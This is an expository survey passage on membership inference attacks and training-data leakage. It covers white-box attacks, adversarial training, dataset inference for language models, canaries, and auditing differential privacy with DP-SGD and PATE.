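$$P(w\mid z_1,\dots,z_n,m_1,\dots,m_n)\;\propto\;\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{n} m_i\,\ell(w,z_i)\Big)$$

Here *m* is 1 for a member and 0 for a non-member, ℓ is the loss on one record, and the temperature *T* sets how random the training is. Adding record *z*₁ to the training set multiplies the probability of each *w* by *e*^(−ℓ/*T*), followed by a rescaling so that the probabilities still add up to 1. When the attacker compares the two cases, with the other records fixed, everything else that depends on the weights cancels. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio is

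$$s=\frac{\tau(z_1)-\ell(w,z_1)}{T}$$

where τ is roughly the typical loss on the record among models that were not trained on it. If τ is 1.2, the observed loss is 0.2 and *T* is 0.5, then *s* is 2. With even odds beforehand, the record is a member with probability 0.88. The weights matter only through the loss, so a black-box attacker who can see the loss needs nothing more.

The algebra is sound, but nobody can compute τ exactly for a neural network. Attackers have to estimate it, usually with reference models, so access to the weights could still help in practice even if the assumption were true.

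Suri, Zhang and Evans (2024), in *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?*, reject the assumption itself. It implies that any two sets of weights with the same total training loss are equally likely. Ordinary training takes steps of a finite size on small random batches, and the resulting noise depends on how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Suri and colleagues derived a different score for this kind of training. Leaving out the terms for weight regularisation, which made almost no difference in their tests, it is

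$$\frac{\ell(w,z_1)}{1+\mu}-\frac{1}{\lambda}\Big(\frac{\|v_1\|^2}{n}+2\,v_0\cdot v_1\Big)$$

where μ is the momentum used in training, λ the learning rate and *n* the number of training records. The vector *v*₁ is the record's weight gradient multiplied by the inverse of the Hessian, the table of the loss's second derivatives. It estimates how strongly the record pulls on the weights. The vector *v*₀ is the same quantity for all the other training records together, averaged over *n*.

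Suppose a model has one weight, *n* is 100 and *v*₁ is 5. At an exact minimum, the training records' gradients sum to zero. If the record is a member, the other records' gradients must cancel its gradient, so *v*₀ is −0.05 and the bracket is 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25. If it is not a member, the other gradients already sum to zero, so *v*₀ is zero and the bracket is +0.25. The bracket's sign therefore shows whether the record is a member, which the record's loss alone would not. Real training stops near a minimum rather than exactly at one, which makes the difference less clear.

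Their experiments support this reading. On a small set of shopping records, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, an attack using only the first term in the bracket identified 0.09% of members, and one using only the second identified 0.70%. An attack using both identified 16.65%, and adding the loss raised this to 19.00%.

The table compares the full score, which Suri and colleagues call the Inverse Hessian Attack, with LiRA. The TPR is again at an FPR of 0.1%.

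| Data | LiRA, AUC | LiRA, TPR | Inverse Hessian, AUC | Inverse Hessian, TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping records, larger set | 0.644 | 0.98% | 0.703 | 7.52% |
| Digits, odd or even | 0.568 | 0.63% | 0.542 | 0.51% |
| Pictures of clothing | 0.578 | 0.63% | 0.594 | 0.89% |

The new attack has a large information advantage because it uses every other training record to compute *v*₀. On the smaller shopping set, its TPR fell from 19.09% to 4.17% when the attacker knew only 90% of the other records, and to 1.59% when the attacker knew 80%.

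Suri and colleagues tried to separate the effect of this knowledge from that of the weights by giving a black-box attack the same knowledge. Its AUC was 0.737, compared with 0.791 for their white-box attack. But LiRA reached 0.767 in the same comparison without that knowledge, so the black-box attack probably didn't use it well. Some of the gain may well come from the weights, but this test doesn't show how much.

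The 2024 derivation also makes assumptions, including that removing one record does not change the Hessian. This is least plausible for unusual records, which are the most at risk. The networks in the table are also tiny, with at most 32 hidden units. On a larger four-layer network, the attack at first found 0.16% of members, compared with LiRA's 9.09%. After the researchers changed a setting that keeps the Hessian calculation stable, the attack found 12.12%, though its AUC was still lower than LiRA's. They don't yet know how to choose that setting in advance.

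Suri and colleagues make a good case that the 2019 theorem does not cover ordinary training. They have not shown that the weights help an outsider much, and they say that the best possible black-box attack might come closer. Their method is more useful to a developer, who has all the training records and may not want to set data aside for reference models. Their method took about an hour to test 1,000 records on a small network, compared with three hours for LiRA.

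Researchers still disagree about how much white-box access helps. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) relies on the 2019 result to call black-box attacks nearly as effective as white-box ones, while *LeakBoost* (2026) says white-box attacks typically get stronger signals. *Sequential Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) develops a white-box attack that uses gradients and a black-box attack that uses losses, both for an attacker who sees several saved versions of a model.

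Golbari, Wasserman and colleagues (2025), in *ImpMIA*, take another approach to the weights. They accept that earlier white-box attacks lag behind the best black-box ones at low false-positive rates. Their attack relies on a theorem about certain networks trained until they classify every training record correctly. The final weights then point in the direction of a weighted sum of gradients, one for each training record:

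$$w=\sum_i \lambda_i\, g_i$$

Here *g* is the gradient of the record's margin, its correct logit minus the highest other logit, and λ is now a coefficient instead of the learning rate. The attacker computes *g* for every candidate and solves for the coefficients so that the gradients, multiplied by their coefficients, add up to the model's weights. Suppose the weights are (3, 1, 1) and three candidates have gradients (1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 1) and (0, 1, −1). The only solution is 2, 1 and 0. The first two candidates are probably members because their coefficients are not zero.

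In theory, only members close to the decision boundary get large coefficients. The attack may therefore find some of the members that a boundary-distance attack is most likely to miss, but miss others that are far from the boundary. It needs no reference models, but its pool of candidates must contain all or much of the training set. Golbari and colleagues report better results than earlier attacks of both kinds when the attacker doesn't know the training settings, the source of the non-members or the share of members. LiRA and RMIA become much weaker under those conditions, so the results don't establish a general white-box advantage.

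### Adversarial training can increase leakage

Adversarial training makes a model's answers stable around each training record. Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019), in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, tested whether this makes those records easier to recognise. They predicted "member" when the model's probability for the correct class was above a threshold, first on the original image and then on an adversarial version computed with PGD. The table gives their results on CIFAR-10 for three kinds of adversarial training at a budget of 8/255.

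| Training | Test accuracy, unaltered images | Membership accuracy, original image | Membership accuracy, adversarial image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.0% | 57.4% | 50.9% |
| PGD, as in Mądry and colleagues | 87.3% | 74.9% | 75.7% |
| Distributional | 90.1% | 67.2% | 64.2% |
| TRADES | 88.0% | 61.2% | 67.1% |

TRADES penalises any difference between the model's outputs on the original and altered images. The best attack's accuracy also rose on photographs of faces, from 55.9% to 68.8%, and on pictures of clothing, from 57.1% to 64.5%.

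Most of the increase comes from robustness that does not carry over to new images. The PGD-trained network classified 96.1% of its training images correctly under attack, but only 46.6% of test images. An attacker who guessed "member" whenever the network classified an image correctly under PGD would be right 74.7% of the time, almost as often as with the tuned threshold. Networks trained with larger perturbation budgets also leaked more, and the best membership accuracy rose from 66.5% at 2/255 to 72.4% at 4/255 and 75.7% at 8/255.

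Song and colleagues also suggest that robust training makes the model depend more on each record. They removed ten training images at a time, retrained, and measured how much the model's confidence on those images changed. Across 60 images, the changes were larger for the robust network.

Choquette-Choo and colleagues found a similar effect with ordinary data augmentation. Training on images shifted by up to five pixels raised a small CIFAR-10 model's test accuracy from 49.7% to 58.7% and weakened the confidence attack. But an attack that queried the model with the same shifts became stronger, because the model had learned the shifted copies too.

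The leak depends on the model fitting its training data. Song and colleagues tested three defences that train for provable robustness. On pictures of clothing, these defences reduced membership inference accuracy from 57.1% to between 50.6% and 52.7%. The defended networks classified at most 90% of their own training images correctly, so they had memorised little. On faces, where the networks fitted the data well, one of these defences raised membership inference accuracy to 76.1%.

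These figures are all average accuracies, not true-positive rates at a low FPR. In *DeMem*, Luo and Li (2024) ran LiRA on adversarially trained networks. At an FPR of 0.1%, it identified 20.3% of members on CIFAR-10 and 67.2% on CIFAR-100 after PGD training, compared with the 8.4% and 27.6% that Carlini and colleagues reported for ordinary networks. The difference is in the same direction as the 2019 finding, but the comparison is rough because the network designs and training sets differed and Luo and Li gave no overall LiRA result for an ordinary network.

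Their results also suggest that a more robust model doesn't necessarily leak more about its membership. On CIFAR-10, TRADES had higher robust accuracy than PGD training (44.4% against 36.0%), yet LiRA identified only 12.1% of its members. In the 2019 experiments, TRADES also leaked less than PGD training, though their robust accuracy was nearly the same.

Luo and Li's own method, DeMem, adds a penalty when losses vary widely within a training batch, which discourages memorisation of unusual records. Adding DeMem to PGD training on CIFAR-10 cut LiRA's TPR from 20.3% to 12.4% and lowered robust accuracy by only about one point. Adding DP-SGD instead of DeMem cut accuracy on unaltered images from 81.3% to 38.6%. But DeMem has no privacy guarantee, and Luo and Li measured its leakage only over whole datasets. A test with mislabelled canaries, like those Aerni and colleagues used, would show whether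 it also protects the most exposed records.

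## Testing membership in the training data of a language model

The developer of a small classifier can set aside random records before training and use them later as non-members. Companies that train language models rarely publish their training text or a random sample held out from it, so an outside tester usually has to collect non-members afterwards. These tend to differ from the members in ways unrelated to the model.

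### Blind baselines

WikiMIA, a test set from 2023, takes its members from Wikipedia pages about events dated before 2017 and its non-members from pages dated 2023 or later. A model whose training data ends between those dates cannot have trained on the non-members. In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) tried to separate the two groups with blind baselines, which are classifiers that don't use a language model.

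The simplest baseline extracted every date in a passage and predicted "member" if the latest one was before 2023. At a false positive rate of 5%, it found 52.3% of the members, while the best published attack with access to a model had found 43.2%. The second baseline was a bag-of-words classifier, which uses the words in a passage but ignores their order. After training on 80% of the labelled passages, it found 94.7% of the members in the rest.

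An attacker would not have those labels, so the bag-of-words classifier is not a rival attack. But its success shows how much the two groups differ, and because of that difference a high score on WikiMIA is not evidence of a leak. An attack may score well only by picking up the same difference, since a model trained before 2023 gives low probabilities to later names and events.

In *LLM Dataset Inference*, Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024) replaced WikiMIA's members with older Wikipedia text that the model had not trained on. Both groups were then non-members, so an attack that detects membership should have had an AUC of 0.5. A leading attack still reached 0.7, about the same as on the original test set.

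Das and colleagues beat the best reported attack on all eight test sets they examined. The table shows five of them.

| Test set | Members / non-members | Measure | Best attack | Blind baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Wikipedia before 2017 / from 2023 | TPR at 5% FPR | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA | Books GPT-3 had memorised / books from 2023 on | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| arXiv, all against one month | Papers before March 2023 / March 2023 | TPR at 1% FPR | 5.9% | 10.6% |
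| arXiv, month against month | February 2023 / March 2023 | TPR at 1% FPR | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| LAION-MI | English image captions / captions translated into English | TPR at 1% FPR | 2.5% | 8.9% |

Narrowing the gap in dates between members and non-members helps, but even one month leaves detectable differences. Papers from March 2023 were about 25 times as likely as those from February to contain terms such as "GPT-4". LAION-MI uses captions selected so that members and non-members are hard to tell apart on average, but a few rare features, including stray Russian letters, still separated some members from the rest.

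### Duplicates and the checkpoint split

The Pile, a public collection of text from more than 20 sources, comes with training and validation sets. Researchers often use these sets to test Pythia, a family of open models trained on the Pile. Using them avoids the problem with dates, but many validation texts overlap heavily with training texts, so it is unclear whether they count as non-members. MIMIR, a benchmark from *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), removes non-members that share too many word sequences with the training set.

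Removing held-out texts that also have copies in the training data creates a new bias. Suppose a developer holds out 1% of documents at random. A text with no copies has a 1 in 100 chance of ending up among the non-members. A text that exists in two copies stays among them only if the developer held out both, and the chance of that is 1 in 10,000. Yet it is about as likely as any other text to appear among the members. Wording typical of widely copied text, such as licence notices, therefore becomes a sign of membership.

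The reverse problem arises when a developer removes duplicates from the training set but not from the validation set. Matthieu Meeus and colleagues found that a bag-of-words classifier could reach an AUC of 0.86 on some splits affected by deduplication. The sound procedure is to remove duplicates from the whole collection and then split it at random, but this has to be done before the model is trained.

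*CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a random split that already exists in Pythia's training run. Pythia's developers removed duplicates from the data, shuffled it and trained on it in that order, saving copies of the model, called checkpoints, along the way. For a checkpoint saved during the first pass through the data, the texts used so far are members and the texts still to come are non-members, so which group a text falls into depends only on the shuffle.

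The Pythia test used the checkpoint at step 97,000, shortly before the first pass through the training data ended at about step 98,500. Four blind baselines did not detect a difference between the groups. Their AUCs were between 0.490 and 0.505, with a standard error of 0.013. The method works only if the developer has published the training data, its order and the checkpoints, which the makers of Llama and Qwen have not done.

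### Six attacks on the clean split

A language model's loss on a text is again the cross-entropy of its tokens, here averaged over them instead of added up. Wang and colleagues tested six scores based on the tokens' probabilities:

- Loss is used as it stands.
- Min-K% averages only over the K% of tokens with the lowest probabilities.
- Min-K%++ first adjusts each token's log-probability for the mean and spread across the vocabulary at that position.
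- The zlib score divides the model's perplexity (*e* to the power of the loss) by the number of bits the text takes up after ordinary file compression. This corrects for repetitive text, which any model predicts well.
- ReCaLL measures how the loss changes when another passage comes first.
- MoPe measures how the loss changes when the tester adds small random changes to the weights.

Two invented five-token texts show why someone might prefer Min-K% to the loss.

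| | Text A | Text B |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.02 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.3 |
| Loss | 0.82 | 0.97 |
| Min-20% | 3.91 | 1.20 |

Text A has the lower loss because most of it is a stock phrase. But its last token is very improbable, and training on the text would probably have raised that token's probability. Min-20% uses only the least likely token in each text, so it ranks text B as more likely to be a member.

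None of this helped on the clean split. Across five Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the six attacks had AUCs between 0.487 and 0.513. MoPe found 2.5% of members at an FPR of 1% on the smallest model, but only 0.6% on the largest. On the 7-billion-parameter OLMo, another open model, the best of five attacks reached an AUC of 0.521. Each test used 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, too few to distinguish an AUC much below 0.525 from the 0.5 expected by chance. The results therefore rule out a strong signal from these attacks, but a faint one could have gone undetected.

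### LiRA with thousands of language models

All six attacks use little compute, so they might have failed because they are weak rather than because the models reveal little about their training data. LiRA, which compares the target's loss on a text with the losses of reference models trained with and without that text, is much stronger on image classifiers. To find out how well it works on text, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models for *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models*. The models had 10 million to 1 billion parameters and were trained on C4, a large collection of web pages. Most attacks used 128 reference models, and each text was in the training data of half of them.

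When models trained in the ordinary way, with one pass over about 20 tokens per parameter, LiRA did better than guessing but never reached an AUC of 0.7. The AUC was 0.592 for the 10-million-parameter model, 0.699 at 85 million, 0.547 at 489 million, 0.654 at 604 million and 0.553 at 1 billion. Training settings may explain some of this variation, since two versions of a 140-million-parameter model had AUCs of 0.678 and 0.573 after one pass. When every model trained on the same 8.3 million texts, LiRA identified more of the training texts for the larger models.

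Even LiRA's most confident accusations were often wrong. Of the 1,000 texts with the highest scores on the 140-million-parameter model, 287 were non-members.

Repeating the data made the attack stronger on average. The attack's AUC was 0.620 against a 44-million-parameter model trained once on its full dataset, and 0.744 against a model of the same design trained twice on half the data, for the same total number of tokens. At low false-positive rates, however, the second pass made the attack slightly less successful. Ten passes raised the attack's AUC against a 140-million-parameter model from 0.573 to 0.797.

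Hayes and colleagues also asked whether the attack would reach the same decision about a text if the developer trained the model again. They trained 127 copies of a 302-million-parameter model on the same texts, changing only the random seed that set the order. If the attack labels a text "member" for *B*₁ of the *B* copies and "non-member" for the other *B*₀, the chance that two randomly chosen copies disagree is

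$$\text{flip}(x)=\frac{2B_1B_0}{B(B-1)}$$

A text labelled a member in 120 of the 127 copies has a flip rate of 0.10, and one labelled a member in 64 has a rate of 0.50. The average AUC was a steady 0.75, but decisions about individual texts varied between copies. At an FPR of 0.1%, about 15% of the texts correctly labelled members had decisions that were statistically indistinguishable from coin tosses.

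These models trained on only about 500,000 texts, rather than the 15 million usually recommended for their size, so the 15% may not apply to ordinary training. Because all 127 copies trained on the same members, the experiment shows how much chance affects whether the attack identifies a member. It doesn't show how often the attack would flag that same text if the developer had left it out, which matters more in a legal dispute.

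A high membership score did not mean that the model could reproduce the text. Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 highest-scoring texts, gave the model the first 50 tokens of each, and computed the probability that it would continue with the next 50 exactly. The highest probability was 0.0067, and most were around 10⁻⁴⁴ or lower. They found no correlation between a text's membership score and the probability of extracting it. However, the model was so small that there was almost nothing to extract, so a correlation would have been hard to see. Larger models memorise more.

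### Why fine-tuning leaks more

Many organisations fine-tune a published model, which means training it further on a smaller collection of their own. Ilić, Cvejoski and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Signature of Memorization in Autoregressive Language Models*, built an attack on such fine-tuned models. They fine-tuned each of ten public models on each of three collections of text, giving 30 cases in which they knew which texts were members. They then trained a small classifier to recognise members from the differences between the fine-tuned model's predictions and the original's at every token.

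The classifier worked on models and collections it had not trained on. The table gives averages over seven transformers (the standard design for language models) and four collections. RefLoss subtracts the base model's loss from the fine-tuned model's, and EZ-MIA uses changes in probability on tokens the fine-tuned model got wrong.

| Attack | AUC | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
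| Loss | 0.622 | 3.6% | 0.9% |
| RefLoss | 0.760 | 5.6% | 1.4% |
| EZ-MIA | 0.887 | 23.0% | 6.1% |
| Learned classifier | 0.908 | 37.5% | 17.1% |

The last column is the least certain. All the detailed rates for the first three attacks are multiples of 0.2%, which suggests that each test had only 500 members. If the number of non-members was similar, it was too small to measure an FPR of 0.1% reliably. Results also varied widely between cases. The learned classifier's AUC was 0.989 for Mistral-7B on news articles and 0.751 for OPT-2.7B on computer code.

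Three differences between fine-tuning and ordinary training help explain the gap. The first is the amount of data. Each fine-tuned model trained on 10,000 texts of 128 tokens, or about one token for every 2,200 parameters in a model with 2.8 billion parameters. Hayes and colleagues used 20 tokens for every parameter, so each text had far less influence. A smaller dataset does not always leak more, though. In their single-pass tests on 140-million-parameter models, the AUC peaked at 0.753 with about a million texts and was below 0.7 with 50,000, perhaps because the model learns little in so short a run.

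Repetition also matters, since the fine-tuned models went over their data three times. The third difference is that the attacker has the base model, which is an almost ideal reference model because it differs from the target only by the fine-tuning. Suppose two texts both have a loss of 2.1 on the fine-tuned model, but one had a loss of 2.6 on the base model and the other 2.15. The first is more likely to be a member, but an attack that uses only the fine-tuned model's loss could not tell them apart. In the table, comparing the two losses raises the AUC from 0.622 to 0.760 without any change to the models.

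The advantage shrinks if the base model had already trained on the text. Ilić and colleagues think this is why the AUC was only 0.781 for Llama-2-7B on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Their attack also needs the model's scores for the whole vocabulary at each token, which closed commercial services don't provide.

### Dataset inference

An author who suspects that a company trained a model on their book can test hundreds of passages from it. *LLM Dataset Inference* therefore proposes testing whether a model was trained on a whole collection of text. A signal too weak to be useful for one passage can become clear when averaged over many.

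For example, suppose an attack has an AUC of 0.54 and its scores for members and non-members follow normal curves with the same spread. The average scores of the two groups then differ by 0.14 standard deviations. With 100 texts in each group, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 16% of the time. This probability, called the p-value, falls to 0.07% with 1,000 texts in each group.

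The procedure has four steps:

1. The author supplies the suspect texts and a private set of comparable texts that the company cannot have obtained, such as unpublished drafts. A trusted third party divides each set into two parts, A and B.
2. The third party computes 52 membership scores for every text in the A parts, using the model's loss.
3. A linear regression on the A parts learns which scores separate the two sets. This step is needed because no single score worked on every kind of text.
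4. The third party applies the learned weights to the B parts and uses a t-test to check whether the averages differ by more than chance would explain.

Maini and colleagues repeated the test with ten random divisions and combined the p-values:

$$p_{\text{combined}}=1-\prod_{i=1}^{10}(1-p_i)$$

This way of combining p-values is cautious, because the combined value can never be lower than the largest of the ten. Ten p-values of 0.01 combine to 0.096, just under their threshold of 0.1. They tested a Pythia model with 12 billion parameters on 20 parts of the Pile. With 1,000 texts, the combined value was below 0.1 for every part, and often below 10⁻³⁰. When they compared two halves of the validation set, which the model had not trained on, the combined value was never below 0.1.

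The very low p-values are hard to reconcile with the near-chance results on the checkpoint split. A p-value of 10⁻³⁰ from 1,000 texts on each side implies an AUC of about 0.64 on single texts. Combining 52 scores on a much larger model might produce an AUC that high. But some of the difference could also come from the texts themselves, if the training and validation sets were deduplicated differently. A blind baseline on the same texts could reveal this problem, but comparing one half of the validation set with the other would not.

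### The dispute over proof

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that neither membership inference nor dataset inference gives sound evidence about a large commercial model. To accuse a company fairly, they say, a claimant must show how often the test would give the same result if the company had not used the text. This requires knowing how models trained without the text behave, but the claimant does not know the rest of the training data and cannot afford to retrain the model.

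Testing other texts on the same model does not show how likely a false accusation is for the disputed article. Suppose half of all models trained without that article would still give it a low loss, while every later article gets a high loss. A test that treats low loss as a sign of membership would have a false positive rate of 0% on the later articles, but a 50% chance of a false accusation over the disputed one.

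Taking non-members from just after the training cutoff reduces the difference between members and non-members but limits which texts anyone can test. Texts assumed to be members because they predate the cutoff may also be missing from the training data. If a company collected a newspaper's archive a year before the official cutoff, articles from the last month before the cutoff were never in the training data.

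Zhang and colleagues object to using drafts for two reasons. A finished text usually differs from its drafts in quality and structure, so a model might have a lower loss on it even without having trained on it. Publication also changes what other people write. Suppose J. K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random, with "Leo Osborne" as likely as "Harry Potter". A model trained on Wikipedia and fan sites, but not on the books, would still assign a higher probability to the published version than to one about Leo Osborne, so the test would wrongly indicate that the model had trained on the books.

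Rezaei and Liu (2022) had described a similar weakness in using membership inference as court evidence in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*. They found that attacks often classify non-members as members when they closely resemble a member, and pointed out that a defendant could challenge the evidence by showing these mistakes to a judge or jury.

The objection to drafts is strong for famous works and weaker for a text that nobody has quoted or discussed. Maini and colleagues require the two sets to come from the same distribution, but their experiments used an existing random split of the Pile, so they do not show that real drafts meet this requirement. The objection about retraining is also weaker for fine-tuned models. Ilić and colleagues completed 70 fine-tuning runs and all their other computation in about 30 hours on one graphics processor. A court could ask a company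 to repeat a run of that size without the disputed texts.

### Planting random text in advance

The false-positive rate is easy to calculate if the owner chooses part of the text at random before publishing it. Such an insertion is called a canary, and researchers also use canaries in privacy audits. A newspaper could draw one string from a list of 1,000 random strings and hide it in the code of a web page. Later, it computes the model's loss on all 1,000 strings and checks where the published one ranks.

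If the company did not train on the page, the model has no connection with the draw, and the published string is equally likely to have any rank. The chance that it is among the lowest *k* of the |𝒳| possible strings is therefore at most

$$\text{FPR}\le\frac{k}{|\mathcal X|}$$

Counting a rank in the lowest 10 of 1,000 as evidence of membership gives a false positive rate of 1%, whatever the model's design or training data. The string must be meaningless and hidden from readers, because the calculation is invalid if people copy it to other pages.

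The test can fail to detect use even though its false-positive rate is guaranteed. A short string that a model trains on once may leave no measurable trace, and a company's filters may remove it. An owner can improve the odds by planting a separate random string in each of many pages. If training gave each string an AUC of only 0.54 against its alternatives, the average rank over 1,000 pages would be at the 46th percentile instead of the 50th. Without training on those pages, an average that low would occur about six times in a million. Like dataset inference, this method combines many weak signals, but it compares each string with randomly drawn alternatives instead of relying on drafts. It can't help with work that is already published.

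Zhang and colleagues also accept watermarks as proof. The owner uses a secret random key to favour certain words throughout a text, then tests whether the model is biased towards the same words. The paper cites work that detected this bias when only 5% of the training text carried the watermark.

### When the model returns only text

Many commercial services return generated text without probabilities, so an outsider cannot compute the loss. The outsider can instead give the model the start of a document and check whether it continues the text word for word. Zhang and colleagues count a word-for-word continuation as sound evidence if it is long, unpredictable and not contained in the prompt, because a match by luck would be extremely unlikely. Such a match shows that the passage was in the training data, though it may have come from someone else's copy.

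Failure to extract a text is only weak evidence that it was not in the training data. In the experiment by Hayes and colleagues, the text that was easiest to extract had a probability of 0.0067, so it would appear about once in 150 attempts. Most of the others would never appear, even though the attack had correctly identified 713 of the 1,000 texts as members.

*Hey, That's My Data! Token-Only Dataset Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) describes CatShift, a method for services that let customers fine-tune a model. The tester fine-tunes the model on part of the suspect dataset and measures how much its output changes on the rest. The change is larger if the model had already trained on the dataset. The tester must still know how large the change would be if the model had not trained on it, so the problem of setting a false-positive rate remains.

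*Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) presents another method that works without probabilities. It can fail if the company trained on fewer than half of the texts in the dataset. The paper considers that case outside the scope of dataset inference, but a publisher would probably disagree if a company had used part of its archive.

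## Using membership inference to audit a privacy guarantee

A developer who controls the training can limit how much any one record affects the trained model. Differential privacy is a limit of this kind, and membership inference is a common way to check whether the software enforces it.

The definition given earlier had one parameter, ε. Most training methods satisfy a slightly weaker version with a second parameter, δ. For any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ in one record, and any set *S* of possible trained models, a training algorithm *M* must satisfy

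$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta$$

The extra term, δ, allows the ε limit to fail with a small probability. Developers usually set it below one divided by the number of records.

### The limit on every membership attack

Let *D* be a training set that contains a particular record, and *D′* the same set without it. An attacker examines the trained model and guesses "member" or "non-member". If *S* is the set of all models that lead the attacker to guess "member", then training on *D* produces a model in *S* with a probability equal to the attack's TPR. Training on *D′* does so with a probability equal to its FPR. Putting these into the definition gives

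$$\text{TPR}\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\text{FPR}+\delta$$

At ε = 1, *e*^ε is 2.72, so an attack with an FPR of 0.1% can have a TPR of at most about 0.27% if δ is negligible. At ε = 8, *e*^ε is 2,981 and the same bound is 298%, which does not limit the TPR. Applying the definition to the models outside *S* gives a second inequality, but at ε = 8 it only lowers the maximum TPR to 99.97%.

Aerni and colleagues point out that differential privacy limits the TPR and FPR for each individual record, including the most vulnerable, with both rates taken over the randomness in training. An ordinary LiRA test averages over many records, so it measures different rates.

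### DP-SGD

Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, developed the version of DP-SGD that most later work builds on. Each training step goes as follows:

1. Pick a random group of records, choosing each record with the same small probability.
2. Compute the weight gradient separately for each record in the group.
3. Clip each gradient. If its L2 length is more than a limit *C*, shrink it to length *C*.
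4. Add up the clipped gradients, add Gaussian noise to every entry, and divide by the expected group size *L*.
5. Change the weights by a small step against the result, and update a running total of the privacy spent.

Steps 3 and 4 together compute

$$\tilde g=\frac{1}{L}\Big(\sum_i \frac{g_i}{\max(1,\|g_i\|_2/C)}+\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2C^2I)\Big)$$

where *g* with the subscript *i* is one record's gradient and σ sets the amount of noise.

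Suppose *C* is 1 and two records have gradients (3, 4) and (0.3, 0.4). The first has length 5, so clipping shrinks it to (0.6, 0.8). The second has length 0.5 and stays as it is. No record can now move the sum by more than 1, so the developer knows how much noise it takes to hide any one of them. Private training works best with large groups, because the noise is then small compared with the sum. With σ at 4, the noise would obscure the sum of these two gradients. In a group of 600 records with similar gradients, the sum could reach several hundred, and the same noise would have little effect on it.

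Every step uses the data again, so the privacy loss builds up. For a particular outcome *o*, the privacy loss *c* is the logarithm of Pr[*M*(*D*) = *o*] divided by Pr[*M*(*D′*) = *o*]. It varies with the noise and is usually well below its worst case. Abadi and colleagues' method of accounting, the moments accountant, makes use of this by computing

$$\alpha(\lambda)=\ln \mathbb E\big[e^{\lambda c}\big],\qquad \delta=\min_\lambda\, e^{\alpha(\lambda)-\lambda\varepsilon}$$

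The developer adds up α over all the steps and converts the total into ε and δ at the end. For Gaussian noise without random sampling, α(λ) is λ(λ + 1)/(2σ²) per step. With σ at 4 and δ at 10⁻⁵, one step gives an ε of 1.23. A hundred steps give 15.1, whereas adding up the ε of each step would give 123.

Random sampling lowers ε much more, because a record affects only the steps that include it. With 1% of the records in each step, Abadi and colleagues calculate an ε of 1.26 for 10,000 steps. The best earlier accounting method gave 9.34 for the same training, so two published values of ε may differ only because one developer used a better proof.

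### PATE

Papernot was not an author of the DP-SGD paper, but he led the work on another private training method, PATE (Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles). Papernot, Abadi and colleagues (2016), in *Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data*, split the private data into separate parts and train one model, called a teacher, on each part. To label a new input *x*, the teachers vote, and the program releases only the class with the most votes after adding noise:

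$$f(x)=\arg\max_j\big\{n_j(x)+\text{Lap}(1/\gamma)\big\}$$

Here *n*ⱼ is the number of votes for class *j*, and Lap(1/γ) is random noise from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/γ. Each record belongs to only one teacher's data, so removing it changes at most one vote. Every label therefore satisfies differential privacy with ε = 2γ. A smaller γ means more noise and more privacy, although one sentence in the paper mistakenly states the reverse.

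The developer can't deploy the teachers themselves, because each new answer would further weaken the privacy guarantee. *On the Protection of Private Information in Machine Learning Systems* (2017) adds that anyone who saw the teachers' weights could learn about their training data. The teachers therefore label a limited number of public inputs, and the developer trains a "student" on those. People can then query the student as often as they like, or even inspect its weights, without any further loss of privacy.

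For MNIST, Papernot and colleagues set γ to 0.05, so each label has an ε of 0.1. Standard accounting for 100 labels gives a total of 5.80. They reduced it to 2.04 by factoring in how strongly the teachers agreed. If 240 of 250 teachers vote for "7" and ten vote for "1", noise of this size changes the winner only about once in 6,000 times, so a single vote hardly matters. The lower ε depends on the private votes, however, so publishing it may reveal a little about the data.

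The student classified 98.00% of MNIST digits correctly at ε = 2.04, while Abadi and colleagues had reached 97% at ε = 8. On SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, a student reached 90.66% at ε = 8.19. The MNIST comparison favours PATE, because its student also learned from unlabelled images that the researchers treated as public. Unlike DP-SGD, PATE needs such images and enough private data to train many separate teachers.

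### Turning the inequality round

A proof of differential privacy applies to an algorithm, and the code may not match it. To audit the code, a tester measures how well an attack works and calculates the smallest ε that would allow this:

$$\varepsilon\ge\ln\frac{\text{TPR}-\delta}{\text{FPR}}$$

Suppose a tester trains 2,000 models independently. Each run has one canary, which the tester inserts in 1,000 runs and withholds in the other 1,000. The attack flags 300 of the inserted canaries and 10 of the withheld ones, giving a TPR of 30% and an FPR of 1%. If δ is negligible, the point estimate for ε is ln 30, or about 3.4.

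That figure may be too high by chance. The 95% confidence interval for the TPR goes down to 27.2%, and the interval for the FPR goes up to 1.83%. Those two values give a lower bound on ε of ln(27.2/1.83), or about 2.7.

If the developer had claimed an ε of 2, the audit would contradict the claim. Unless the sample was unlucky, the proof, the code or the reported settings must contain a mistake. A claim of 3 would pass, because the lower bound is below 3 even though the point estimate is above it. A claim of 8 would pass easily, but the audit would not confirm it, because the guarantee covers every record and every attack, and the tester tried only one kind of canary and one attack. If an audit arrives at an ε of zero, the attack may simply have been weak.

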